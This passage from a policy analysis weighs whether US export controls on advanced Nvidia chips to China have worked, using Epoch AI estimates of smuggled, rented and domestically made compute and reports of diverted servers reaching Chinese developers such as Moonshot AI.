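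The evidence for a long delay is weaker. According to Epoch, the Super Micro indictment dates the first diverted B200s to April 2025, only months after Nvidia began to ship them in quantity. Being a generation behind was also not a great handicap then. In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, according to the think tank IFP.

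### The case that refusal has failed

A critic can accept all of these figures and still argue that the controls have achieved little. Using Epoch's smuggling estimate, lawful purchases, smuggled chips, rented chips and Chinese-made chips total about 3.05 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 3 million that Chinese companies were assumed to buy if there were no controls. On this view, denying licences mainly changed where Chinese companies got their computing power, and also gave Chinese chip makers customers who would otherwise have chosen Nvidia.

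The critic can add that a few leading developers matter more than the national total. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled computing power is comparable to all the computing power that xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the end of 2025. The best-funded Chinese developers can outbid everyone else for smuggled chips, so a shortage might fall mostly on companies that worry US officials less. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald describes, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers belong to a drone distributor, which got them from an offshoot of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents.

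The first argument is weaker than it seems. Chinese companies would have made some chips and rented others even without controls, so the fair comparison is with a total above 3 million. The H100-equivalent also measures only peak speed, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips perform as well as their specifications suggest. Chinese manufacturers cannot easily fill the gap as demand grows. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest of them, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

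The argument about leading developers is harder to answer because nobody has published a reliable account of who holds the smuggled chips. Chips spread among hundreds of buyers, a few hundred each, would be of limited use for training the largest models. But if two or three developers hold most of them, the controls may have failed to stop their main targets. The size of the alleged Super Micro scheme makes some concentration plausible, though the servers could have gone to many customers once they reached China.
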